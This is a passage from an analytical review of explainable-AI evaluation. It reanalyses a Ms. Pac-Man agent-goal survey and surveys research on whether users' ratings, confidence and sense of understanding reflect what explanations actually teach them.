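Here Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a in state s, and E denotes expected value. For the drone, the parts are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for down, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for up. In the survey, participants saw the forecast as a chart with a written summary. Towers had the language model GPT-4o write the summaries because the charts are hard to follow without some knowledge of reinforcement learning.

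The next-action sentence simply stated what the agent would do next, such as move left.

The heatmap marked the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's next action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed it to correct a fault in the heatmaps by Greydanus and colleagues, which highlight anything that changes the network's scores for any action. In chess, for example, removing a queen changes the value of almost every move, so the older heatmaps highlight her even when she has nothing to do with the move in question. The newer method alters one feature of the screen or board at a time and calculates

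S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

Δp is how far the chosen action's score falls relative to the other actions' scores, and D is how much the alteration changes those other scores relative to one another. S is therefore high only when a feature matters to the chosen action and has little effect on the rest.

### How often participants were right

Only the video gave participants a good chance of recognising the agent's goal. The last row below is a calculation of what 100 people would score by guessing.

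| Explanation | Accuracy | People with at least one of four right | People with three or four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
| Guessing | 25% | 68 | 5 |

The results for the next-action sentence and the heatmap are about what guessing would produce. The reward forecast did help, since guessing would almost never produce 34.9% accuracy over 400 answers. The paper's abstract is therefore imprecise when it reports that only one explanation beat chance. The body makes a narrower claim, that the video was the only explanation to do significantly better than chance for all four goals.

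One goal accounted for more than half of the benefit of the reward forecast. Participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other three agents. Towers and colleagues point out that this agent is the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign alone, though about half of the answers for it were still wrong.

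The other three goals should also have produced different forecasts, with a steady half-point for survival, frequent whole points for dots and rare ones for pills and ghosts. But to use this information, participants needed to know how each reward function worked. The differences may also have been hard to see. An agent that cannot predict exactly when it will reach a dot spreads the expected point over several steps. If it eats a dot every two or three steps, its forecast could level off between a third and a half of a point per step, which looks much like the forecast for survival.

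With the video, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that ate pills and ghosts about as often as they identified it correctly. For the agent that tried to lose a life, people chose the right goal 45 times, pills and ghosts 28 times, and survival 21 times. Some of these mistakes are understandable, since an agent trying to lose a life and one trying to eat a ghost may both run straight at the ghost.

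Participants who saw the next-action sentence identified the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, partly because they chose "survive" so often. They chose it 144 times in 400 answers, compared with 111 for dots, 86 for losing a life and 59 for pills and ghosts. On the three other goals they were right only about 23% of the time. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible, though they say this needs more research. If they are right, this preference is a serious problem for debugging, because developers most need an explanation when an agent has learned something strange.

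The heatmap results seem to show a consistent misreading. For every one of the four agents, the most popular answer was wrong:

- People thought the dot-eater was after pills and ghosts.
- They thought the pill-and-ghost agent was trying to survive.
- They thought the surviving agent was after pills and ghosts.
- They thought the agent that wanted to lose a life was eating dots.

Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the features that people think matter for a goal and the features that the network relies on. This explanation is plausible and resembles the mistake about the Breakout tunnel, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. If people had chosen at random, the most popular answer would have had a three in four chance of being wrong for each agent, and so about a 32% chance of being wrong for all four. The clearest sign of a shared misreading comes from the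 agent whose goal was to lose a life. Of the 100 answers about its goal, 37 were eating dots, and 25 were the next most popular option.

Response times for right and wrong answers differed significantly only with the next-action sentence (p = 0.029), where right answers took longer. The researchers think participants used the extra time to imagine how the move could serve each goal. However, they ran this test once for each of the four explanations, which gives a nearly one in five chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if there were no real differences.

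### Whether confident answers were better

Towers and colleagues report the accuracy for each label on the five-point confidence scale. The table below combines the labels into two groups. Its figures were calculated from the published counts and are not reported in the paper.

| Explanation | Right when "confident" or "very confident" | Right otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 154 of 271 (57%) | 59 of 129 (46%) |
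| Reward forecast | 66 of 180 (37%) | 74 of 220 (34%) |
| Next-action sentence | 61 of 220 (28%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Heatmap | 45 of 188 (24%) | 46 of 212 (22%) |
| All four | 326 of 859 (38%) | 233 of 741 (31%) |
| All except the video | 172 of 588 (29%) | 174 of 612 (28%) |

Confidence barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones unless participants had seen the video. Even with the video, the 11-point gap is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of about 1 to 22 points. This interval treats all answers as independent, although each participant gave four.

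The gap of 6.5 points across all four explanations also overstates how informative people's confidence was. Participants were confident more often with the video, and it made everyone more accurate. If confident answers had been no better than the others within each explanation, overall accuracy would still have been about 36% for confident answers and 33% for the others. So about half of the gap comes from which explanation people saw, and only the rest reflects an ability to tell their better answers from their worse ones.

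Resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, was therefore very low. With answers grouped by the five confidence labels, it was 0.0024 across all 1,600 answers, about 1% of the maximum possible. Reviewer B in the earlier example reached 17%. If a manager rechecked every answer marked below "confident", she would recheck 46% of the answers and find 49% of the mistakes, compared with about 46% if she chose the same number of answers at random.

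Pooling the answers of 100 people may hide better resolution within individuals, but four answers per explanation are too few to check this.

### How overconfident participants were

Towers and colleagues conclude that participants were often highly overconfident. Participants were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, but only 35% of all answers were right. The difference between these percentages does not show how overconfident participants were, because the two percentages measure different things.

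How overconfident participants were depends on what they meant by the labels. If "confident" and "very confident" both meant a 50% chance of being right, and every lower label meant a pure guess at 25%, average confidence would be 38%, only about 3 percentage points above actual accuracy. If the top two labels meant 70% and the others 40%, average confidence would be 56%, which is 21 points above actual accuracy.

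The "very confident" answers are easier to interpret. Leaving out the video, participants got 32 of the 124 right (26%), so these answers were clearly overconfident. They made up only about a tenth of the answers given with those three explanations.

### Ratings of ease and understanding

After each set of four questions, participants rated their overall confidence, how easy the goal was to identify, and how well the explanation helped them understand it. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

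| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants were most accurate with the video, which also got the highest ratings. They were second most accurate with the reward forecast, but it got the lowest ratings on all three questions. The next-action sentence was rated almost as highly as the video for understanding, although participants who saw it were barely more accurate than chance. The sentence is short and easy to follow, so a participant may well have understood it completely while learning very little about the agent's goal.

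Towers and colleagues report that ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with accuracy. This could mean two things, and the evidence for each differs.

The paper tested whether people who gave an explanation higher ratings also got more questions right with it, and found no such relationship. This matters to a manager who wants to know which of her reviewers have understood an explanation. But the test was unlikely to find a relationship for the heatmap or the next-action sentence. If nearly everyone is guessing, differences in their scores are mostly luck, which ratings can't predict. The video is a better test, but four questions still give a very rough measure of ability. Someone with an even chance on each question will get one or none right 31% of the time, and three or four right just as often, so the test could easily miss a weak relationship.

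The other possible meaning, which matters to a developer choosing between tools, is that explanations with higher average ratings did not produce higher accuracy. Across the four explanations, the correlation with accuracy is positive: 0.75 for confidence, 0.63 for ease and 0.43 for understanding. Without the video, all three correlations are negative. Four explanations are far too few to establish a correlation in either direction. But a developer who used the ratings to choose between the reward forecast and the next-action sentence would have picked the one that produced lower accuracy.

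Towers and colleagues also found that when people gave the video and the next-action sentence the same rating, they were about 20 points more accurate with the video. A rating of 4 for understanding is therefore a poor guide to how much someone knows unless we also know how well people usually do with that explanation.

### Whether the explanations caused the overconfidence

Towers and colleagues write that the explanations "caused users to overestimate their goal-predictive abilities". Their experiment cannot show this, because the paper describes no condition in which people saw only the game screen. Participants might have been just as confident without any explanation, because most people know roughly how Pac-Man works.

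The sentence describing the agent's next action is a poor substitute for a condition with no explanation. We cannot tell from it how confident participants would have been without it, and it was one of the explanations they thought they understood best. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes replace such a condition, and Towers calls both the next-action sentence and the heatmap baselines.

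Other researchers have included a control group that saw no explanations. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, divided 124 people into four groups to study an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw heatmaps, one saw bars showing the types of reward the agent predicted, one saw both, and the control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, also compared their explanations with the original game screens alone. A similar group in the Ms. Pac-Man survey would have shown how much each explanation added to accuracy and to confidence.

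The experiment does support a more limited causal claim, that something about the form of these explanations affected confidence without a matching effect on accuracy. The same 100 people saw all four explanations in random order, so differences between explanations are unlikely to come from differences between people. Participants were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers with the next-action sentence but only 45% with the reward forecast, although the forecast made them more accurate. The sentence may have raised confidence, or the forecast chart may have lowered it by looking technical. Without a control group, there is no way to tell which.

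### Other limits of the experiment

Some participants may not have been paying attention. They had to pass comprehension questions at the start, but the researchers included no later attention checks and say they would add some if they repeated the study. The median participant finished in 14 minutes and 8 seconds, which allows at most about 53 seconds per question. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them. Careless or confused answers would push accuracy towards 25% and weaken any link between accuracy and confidence. However, inattention and confusion cannot fully explain the results, because the same people were right 53% of the time with the video.

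The agents also made some odd moves. The researchers trained them for 10 million steps and suggest that 200 million might reduce their number. Each goal had only one agent, so a single badly trained agent would have affected a quarter of the answers.

The comparison also favoured the video and the reward forecast. Towers and his colleagues had developed both to show what an agent would do or gain in the future, and then tested them on a question about long-term goals. This does not make the results wrong, and the forecast did poorly despite the advantage. But the ranking only shows how well each explanation helped members of the public identify goals. Towers and his colleagues had originally presented the forecast as a tool for researchers and developers, who would know how to read it.

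The heatmap had done much better on chess puzzles, a task that suited it. Puri and colleagues tested 40 fairly strong players, who solved 72.4% of the puzzles with this kind of heatmap and 56.7% with no heatmap. They solved only 40.8% with the older heatmaps by Greydanus and colleagues, apparently because those heatmaps highlighted pieces irrelevant to the solution. A developer who wants to know why an agent made a particular move might therefore learn more from the newer heatmap than from the video, but participants in the Ms. Pac-Man survey were not asked about that.

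## Do high ratings show that an explanation works?

People in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment rated a one-line description of the agent's next move almost as highly as the video, although it barely helped them name the agent's goal. A researcher who had collected only ratings, as is common, would have counted the description as a success. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) criticised the field for relying on ratings of trust and preference, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) made much the same complaint.

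The step from "people rated it highly" to "it works" depends on three assumptions:

- People can tell how well they understand the AI.
- Their ratings express that understanding, and not how much they liked the explanation or how easily they read it.
- What they understand is what their task requires.

High ratings can mislead if any one of these assumptions is false. Most experiments that test them used AI systems that make single decisions, such as classifying a curve or answering a question, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

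### The case for ratings

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, who wrote the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, make the best case for ratings in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They argue that no text is an explanation in itself, because whether it explains anything depends on what the reader already knows and is trying to do. An expert can judge a text clear and precise even though it leaves the intended user's question unanswered. They therefore define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, which only the users can report. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) adds that researchers should measure satisfaction in people who are trying to understand a system or get something done with it, and that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified.

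Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize a chain of effects. Good, satisfying explanations would help users form an accurate mental model, meaning their own picture of how the system works. An accurate mental model would then lead users to trust the system to the right degree and perform well with it. The researchers recommend measuring every link in this chain.

At a meeting of researchers in explainable AI, 35 people judged whether each of nine statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for a scale measuring satisfaction with explanations. Eight statements passed, and many people found the ninth, about irrelevant details, confusing. Then eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference, though with so few raters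 it fell just short of statistical significance.

The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. A reader can notice that a text is sparse without understanding the subject, and nobody tested what the eight raters had learned. The result suggests that the scale can detect an explanation that looks bad, but it doesn't show how people would rate one that looks good and is empty or wrong. Later researchers disagree about whether the scale has been validated. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call it validated, while Baer and colleagues say it has never had a proper psychometric validation.

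Hoffman and colleagues proposed using the scale alongside other measures. They warn in the same paper that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and they recommend asking users to predict what the AI will do, say how confident they are, and justify the prediction in their own words. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), still treats satisfaction, mental models and performance as separate things to measure. The inference that high ratings show an explanation works comes from people who use the scale without the other measures.

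### Whether people can tell how well they understand

Baer and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 200 people, using explanations whose faithfulness they controlled. Participants saw a series of curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. The answer depended on a peak or valley that looked much like the random bumps around it, so people needed a heatmap to find it. One group saw a heatmap centred on the decisive feature. The other three groups saw it shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the feature. Everyone practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's decision after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

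| Overlap with the decisive feature | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Self-reported understanding fell much less than accuracy did. The share of participants who agreed that they understood how the AI works was 59% with fully correct heatmaps, 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right. About 20 people in the 70% group said they understood, but only four in the group could name the pattern, so at least 16 of those 20 were mistaken or could not put what they knew into words. They had just finished a practice round in which they saw from the AI's answers that they were wrong about half the time.

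The ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Across the five statements that people rated, those correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, so each rating accounted for between 8% and 18% of the variance in accuracy. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. Outside an experiment, people rarely know how faithful an explanation is. A developer would have to establish that the heatmap was correct before treating users' ratings as a sign of what they had learned.

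Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, as with the heatmap in the Ms. Pac-Man survey. If everyone in a group guesses, their scores on 20 questions will have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the spread in the 70% and 55% groups was only slightly larger. The 85% group is more informative because its scores varied much more than guessing would explain. Some people in it had therefore learned something, but for most of the statements, their ratings were unrelated to how much they had learned. With 51 people, though, a true correlation of 0.25 could easily come out near zero. Baer and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and the claim that ratings stop predicting scores as soon as an explanation is slightly wrong needs a larger study.

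People do have some idea of how well they understand. Average ratings fell as the heatmaps got worse, so a developer using them to choose between the perfect heatmap and the one at 55% would have picked the better one. When there was a pattern to find, people who found it were also somewhat more likely to say they had. But people seem unable to notice when an explanation has taught them nothing. Ratings can therefore sometimes rank two explanations correctly, but that doesn't justify an evaluation's claim that "40% of users understood the system".

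### What a rating expresses

A person might know exactly how well she understands an AI and still give a rating that reflects something else. One sign is that people's answers to different questions are correlated. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, participants rated statements about the level of detail, their own understanding and other matters. These ratings correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.83 on average, but with accuracy at no more than 0.24. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings of 30 explanations on eight qualities, including completeness, trust and fairness. An explanation that scored well on one quality often scored well on the others.

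High agreement between the items on a scale may mean that good explanations tend to be good in every respect, or that people form one overall impression and express it whatever the question is. Psychologists normally welcome such agreement, and Hoffman and colleagues cite it in support of their scale, but we cannot tell from it which of these the scale is measuring.

Shymanski and colleagues wrote explanations that had the form of an explanation but no useful content. They call these "placebic", a term psychologists introduced in the 1970s. Participants chose the age at which people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to collect the most money over their lives. An assistant then explained the best answer. An empty explanation might be that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run, which only restates the answer. The useful version is that this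 person will live long and should therefore file late to get higher monthly payments. The researchers divided 189 people into three equal groups, who completed ten practice cases and then ten test cases without help.

| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |

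People who read the useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than those who read the empty ones. The empty explanations were no better than none. The evidence that the useful explanations were better than none is weaker, since the difference was statistically significant for the bonus money people earned but not for the size of their errors (p = 0.073).

Both kinds of explanation left people equally satisfied with the assistant. Shymanski and colleagues used an equivalence test, which narrowly ruled out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). This is stronger evidence of similar satisfaction than merely failing to find a difference.

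Only one of the paper's three ratings, satisfaction with the assistant, supports its summary that users found empty and useful explanations equally satisfying. Participants also rated how well the practice had prepared them for the test and how much the explanations had helped them. On these two ratings, the researchers could not show either that the groups differed or that they were equivalent. Higher scores on these two ratings also correlated with smaller errors (0.39 and 0.32), while higher satisfaction with the assistant did not (0.07).

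The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of this. Two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction with the assistant were about enjoyment: "I enjoyed the AI agent" and a similar one about enjoying the collaboration. People can enjoy an assistant that teaches them nothing. The statements about the explanations' helpfulness, such as whether they gave insight for solving future cases, come closer to self-reported understanding, and they did better. A researcher who wants to know whether people learned something should at least ask about helpfulness rather than enjoyment.

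However, even the better ratings may reflect little insight. The software showed participants their error after every case, in both practice and the test, and they filled in the survey afterwards. Someone who has just missed by five years ten times in a row is unlikely to report that the practice prepared them well. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people's ratings followed their performance more closely than the kind of explanation they had received. Users of a real explanation seldom get this feedback before rating it.

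Pafla and colleagues (2024) found that people who rated explanations more highly judged an AI's answers less accurately. In their study, 136 people read short passages, saw the AI's answer to a question about each passage, and judged whether the answer was right. Some groups saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a sentence or two of text, and others saw none. People who were more satisfied with the explanations did worse at judging the answers (a correlation of −0.25), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26) and especially those who trusted the AI more (−0.38).

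This is partly due to the study's design. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and did not tell the participants. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones, so nearly all of their mistakes came from believing the AI when it was wrong, and satisfied participants were more likely to believe it.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the AI being right half the time. Suppose a trusting reader accepts every right answer and 80% of the wrong ones, while a sceptic accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the trusting reader judges 60% of the answers correctly and the sceptic 80%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the trusting reader reaches 96% and the sceptic only 89%. They do equally well when the AI is right about five times in six. The negative correlations therefore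 do not show that satisfied people perform badly in general. They do suggest that the ratings partly measured people's willingness to go along with the AI, which helps or harms their accuracy depending on how often the AI is wrong.

People rated individual explanations as clearer and more helpful when the AI's answer was right than when it was wrong, and this affected ratings more than the type of explanation did. The heatmaps that people liked least came from integrated gradients, a method that scores each word by its contribution to the AI's output. People who saw these heatmaps judged 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw words highlighted by other people and 79% for those who saw no highlighting. These differences could be due to chance, but a developer who relied on the ratings would have discarded the method with the highest accuracy and had no evidence that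 the top-rated method was better than no highlighting.

### Understanding for which task

Even people who judge their own understanding well and rate it honestly may have in mind a different ability from the one they will need. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some of the people with the most correct predictions described the wrong pattern, while nine of the 17 people in the 85% group who named the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. Across the whole experiment, 23 people described only the heatmap, saying for instance that the AI looked at the hot areas.

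Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2020 that the task also matters when choosing between explanations. They used a simulated AI that judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was wrong a quarter of the time. One version explained its judgement by showing four photographs of similar meals, as classified by the AI, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Mistakes were visible in both types of explanation. In one example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with sauce.

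In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. Baer and colleagues also used this test, which is called forward simulation. In the second experiment, a different group judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
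|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| **Making one's own decision** | | |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's decisions preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while those who had to judge the food preferred explanations that listed ingredients. But the people judging the food were 15 points worse at overruling wrong recommendations with the ingredient explanations than with the similar meals. They rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations about equally with both. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the two experiments and got the same main results.

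People who saw either kind of explanation rated their understanding of the AI higher than people who saw only its recommendation did, and they also made more accurate decisions (74% compared with 68%). The ratings therefore correctly indicated that having an explanation was better than having none. They failed as a guide to choosing between the two explanations, which is the kind of choice designers usually face.

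These results also count against some objective tests. In forward simulation, people predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, including when it was wrong (40% and 41%). Someone relying on that test would have concluded that the explanations were equally good and missed the 15-point difference that appeared when people made real decisions. Replacing ratings with a scored test is therefore not enough if the test measures an ability that people will not use.

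Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. People who have to predict the AI's decision must read its explanations, while people who have to judge a plate of food can accept the AI's recommendation after a glance. The researchers also asked 11 people to do the second task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, like the people in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people study them. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small and mostly graduate students.

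If attention is the reason, the objection to forward simulation is weaker for some jobs than for others. An engineer investigating a faulty agent is studying the AI itself, so in that respect she is closer to the people predicting the AI than to someone checking their dinner. A supervisor who has to approve an agent's actions all day while doing other work is more like the person checking dinner, and a test that forces her to concentrate will overstate how much she uses the explanation.

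Hoffman and colleagues had already warned against relying on a single task. They cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour, and a 1984 study in which people controlled a simulated factory process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even wrong.

### Ratings of explanations for agents

There is less evidence of this kind for agents that take a series of actions. The most detailed comes from the Ms. Pac-Man survey. Towers and colleagues read two earlier studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, as finding a similar split between what people reported and what they could do. The Septon study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), combined a summary of an agent's behaviour with a breakdown of its expected rewards.

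*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) looks at agents that divide tasks among themselves. It compares a new summary of the whole team's plan with a set of side-by-side flowcharts, one for each agent. Twenty people used both. They did better on questions about how the agents coordinated when they used the new summary, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. The researchers suggest this was because people were used to flowcharts. Twenty people are too few to show that the ratings were equal, and a larger group might have shown a clearer preference for the new summary.

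Still, the result resembles one from the Ms. Pac-Man study, where the chart of future rewards got the lowest ratings for understanding but helped people more than the one-line sentence did. In both studies, people underrated an explanation in a form they had probably never seen before. If this is a general tendency, ratings will be biased against new kinds of explanation, which are what researchers most often use ratings to evaluate. Two studies are not enough to establish that, and an unfamiliar chart can also get a low rating because it is bad.

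### What ratings remain good for

Ratings can help predict whether people will use an explanation. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach write in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* that how transparent a technology seems to people is a crucial influence on their trust, satisfaction and use of it. Buçinca and colleagues also acknowledge that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's explanations when they don't have to, which forward simulation does not measure.

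Ratings can also locate faults if the questions are specific. In the study of 30 explanations, people placed each one on a scale from too simple to too complex, and the most satisfying ones clustered around the middle. A designer can learn what to change from an answer at either end, but not from a low score for overall satisfaction. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 35% of the people who saw the fully correct heatmaps thought that the explanations seemed complete. The heatmaps were in fact incomplete, since they did not distinguish peaks from valleys.

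Ratings may also be more informative when they come from experts in the subject. A chess master, for example, might notice that an explanation of a move is empty when a beginner would not. The people in these experiments were mostly members of the public with no special knowledge of the task. Shymanski and colleagues mention evidence that experts' ratings are more informative, but they could not test this in their own study because almost none of their participants claimed to be experts on Social Security.

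Ratings are also quick to collect, which matters to a team that changes its explanations every week and cannot run a full experiment each time. Hoffman and colleagues face a similar problem with mental models, which take hours of interviews to assess. They suggest studying 10 or 12 people in depth and, if the quality of their mental models matches their performance, measuring only performance in later studies. A team could treat ratings the same way, by testing some of its users on the real task and checking whether those who give high ratings also do well. It would need many more than 12 people, because the correlations have been weak. It would also have to repeat the check whenever the explanations changed, because in Baer and colleagues' experiment, shifting the heatmap by 15% of its width removed most of the link between ratings and accuracy.

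## Why explanations feel understood

Many people in Baer and colleagues' experiment said they understood the AI but could not name the pattern it used. Researchers have proposed several causes for this kind of mistake. People may take a rough idea of a system for a detailed one, read things into an explanation that it does not contain, assume that the machine reasons as they would, overlook false statements, or mistake ease of reading for understanding. These causes can work together, but they lead to different predictions. Sceptics reply that hard questions and careless ratings would produce overconfidence without any of these causes.

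### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a crossbow or a bicycle works until they try to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, people first rated how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote out how some of these worked and rated their understanding again. Next, they answered a question that required the knowledge, read an expert's account, and gave further ratings. Ratings consistently fell after people tried to explain. Nobody has to mark the written explanations, because the participants themselves judge that their earlier ratings were too high.

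General vanity is not enough to account for the fall. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge themselves much more accurately on facts, stories and procedures. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the illusion to features that explanatory understanding has and other kinds of knowledge lack. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four that he and Rozenblit proposed:

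- People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen.
- People who can name the main parts of a system assume that they know how the parts work.
- It is hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Someone either knows the capital of Peru or does not, but an account of how an agent chooses its moves could always go a level deeper.
- People recall facts every day but rarely have to explain a complex system, so they seldom find out that they can't.

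Specialists may also overestimate their own understanding. Keil (2012), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that scientists may not differ much from lay people in this respect, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers of science should take the possibility seriously. It would be consistent with the behaviour of the researchers who published claims about game-playing agents after looking at heatmaps, without further testing.

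If this account is right, people should become less confident when they try to explain a mechanism, but not when they merely think about the subject. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a study by Fernbach and colleagues in which explaining in detail how a political policy works weakened people's illusion that they understood it, while listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not. Similarly, a reviewer should become less confident if she has to explain how an agent uses what is on the screen to choose its next action, but not if she lists her reasons for trusting the agent.

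Chromik and colleagues tried Rozenblit and Keil's procedure on an AI that uses seven facts about each loan applicant to predict whether they will fail to repay. The AI was a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote. Participants saw a table of 16 applications, with values that raised the predicted risk in red and values that lowered it in blue. Forty people did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the facts the AI used, 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more, and 7 meant they knew how much each value counted and how the values interacted.

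| Average rating | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing 50 to 100 words on how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the eight test questions, people on the video call averaged 2.85 correct answers and people online averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

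Chromik and colleagues conclude that both groups had the illusion. But people with the illusion usually lower their ratings after trying to explain, and only the video-call group clearly did so. The online group's ratings hardly changed until people saw their results, then dropped by one point. That drop shows that people had expected to do better, but not that they had overestimated how well they could explain the AI, since anyone who learns that she got three out of eight questions right has a reason to lower her rating.

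The researchers attribute the difference between the groups to effort. People on the call spent 10.9 minutes writing their explanations, while people online spent 6.7. Effort is a plausible reason, though people may also be more modest when somebody is watching.

Most of the online group's feeling of understanding was there before they saw any explanation. They rated their understanding at 4.33 beforehand, and the explanations added only 0.42. After seeing their results, people rated themselves lower than at the start. Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone before showing the explanations, so we can't tell how much people learned from them.

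Six of the participants on the call thought aloud as they worked, and their comments give some idea of how the feeling of understanding arises. They turned striking cases into rules, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. People who remembered such a rule sometimes missed that another fact, such as gender, had also affected the prediction. Some said it was hard to judge when an unusual case should change their general view.

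### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

Every explanation leaves something out. A reader who doesn't notice a gap may fill it with an assumption and then treat that assumption as part of the explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) looked for this in 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning.

The AI in this study used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to predict whether a person had a high risk of a disease. Participants saw four kinds of explanation. All four were faithful to the model, because the researchers used simple models whose workings they could inspect. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, a bar chart of how important each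 measurement is shows whether glucose matters most, but not whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk, because the bars show how much a measurement matters without showing the direction of its effect.

| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how two measurements affect one person's result | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
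| Smallest change that would alter the result | 53% | 39% |
| The complete model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures in the last column are calculations from the paper's regression results. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was the right answer four times. With the map, many people concluded that the two measurements on it were the most important ones for that person, but the researchers had picked those two at random from the measurements that had any importance.

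Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On statements that the explanation settled, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, and this held for all four explanations. Xuan and colleagues call this confidence well calibrated, but calibration requires confidence to match accuracy, and their finding is closer to resolution. Average confidence on these statements was 72 and average accuracy was 64%, so people were about 8 points overconfident if we read the ratings as probabilities. On the statements left open, average confidence was still 67 but accuracy was no higher than 39% for any explanation, so people were overconfident by at least 28 points.

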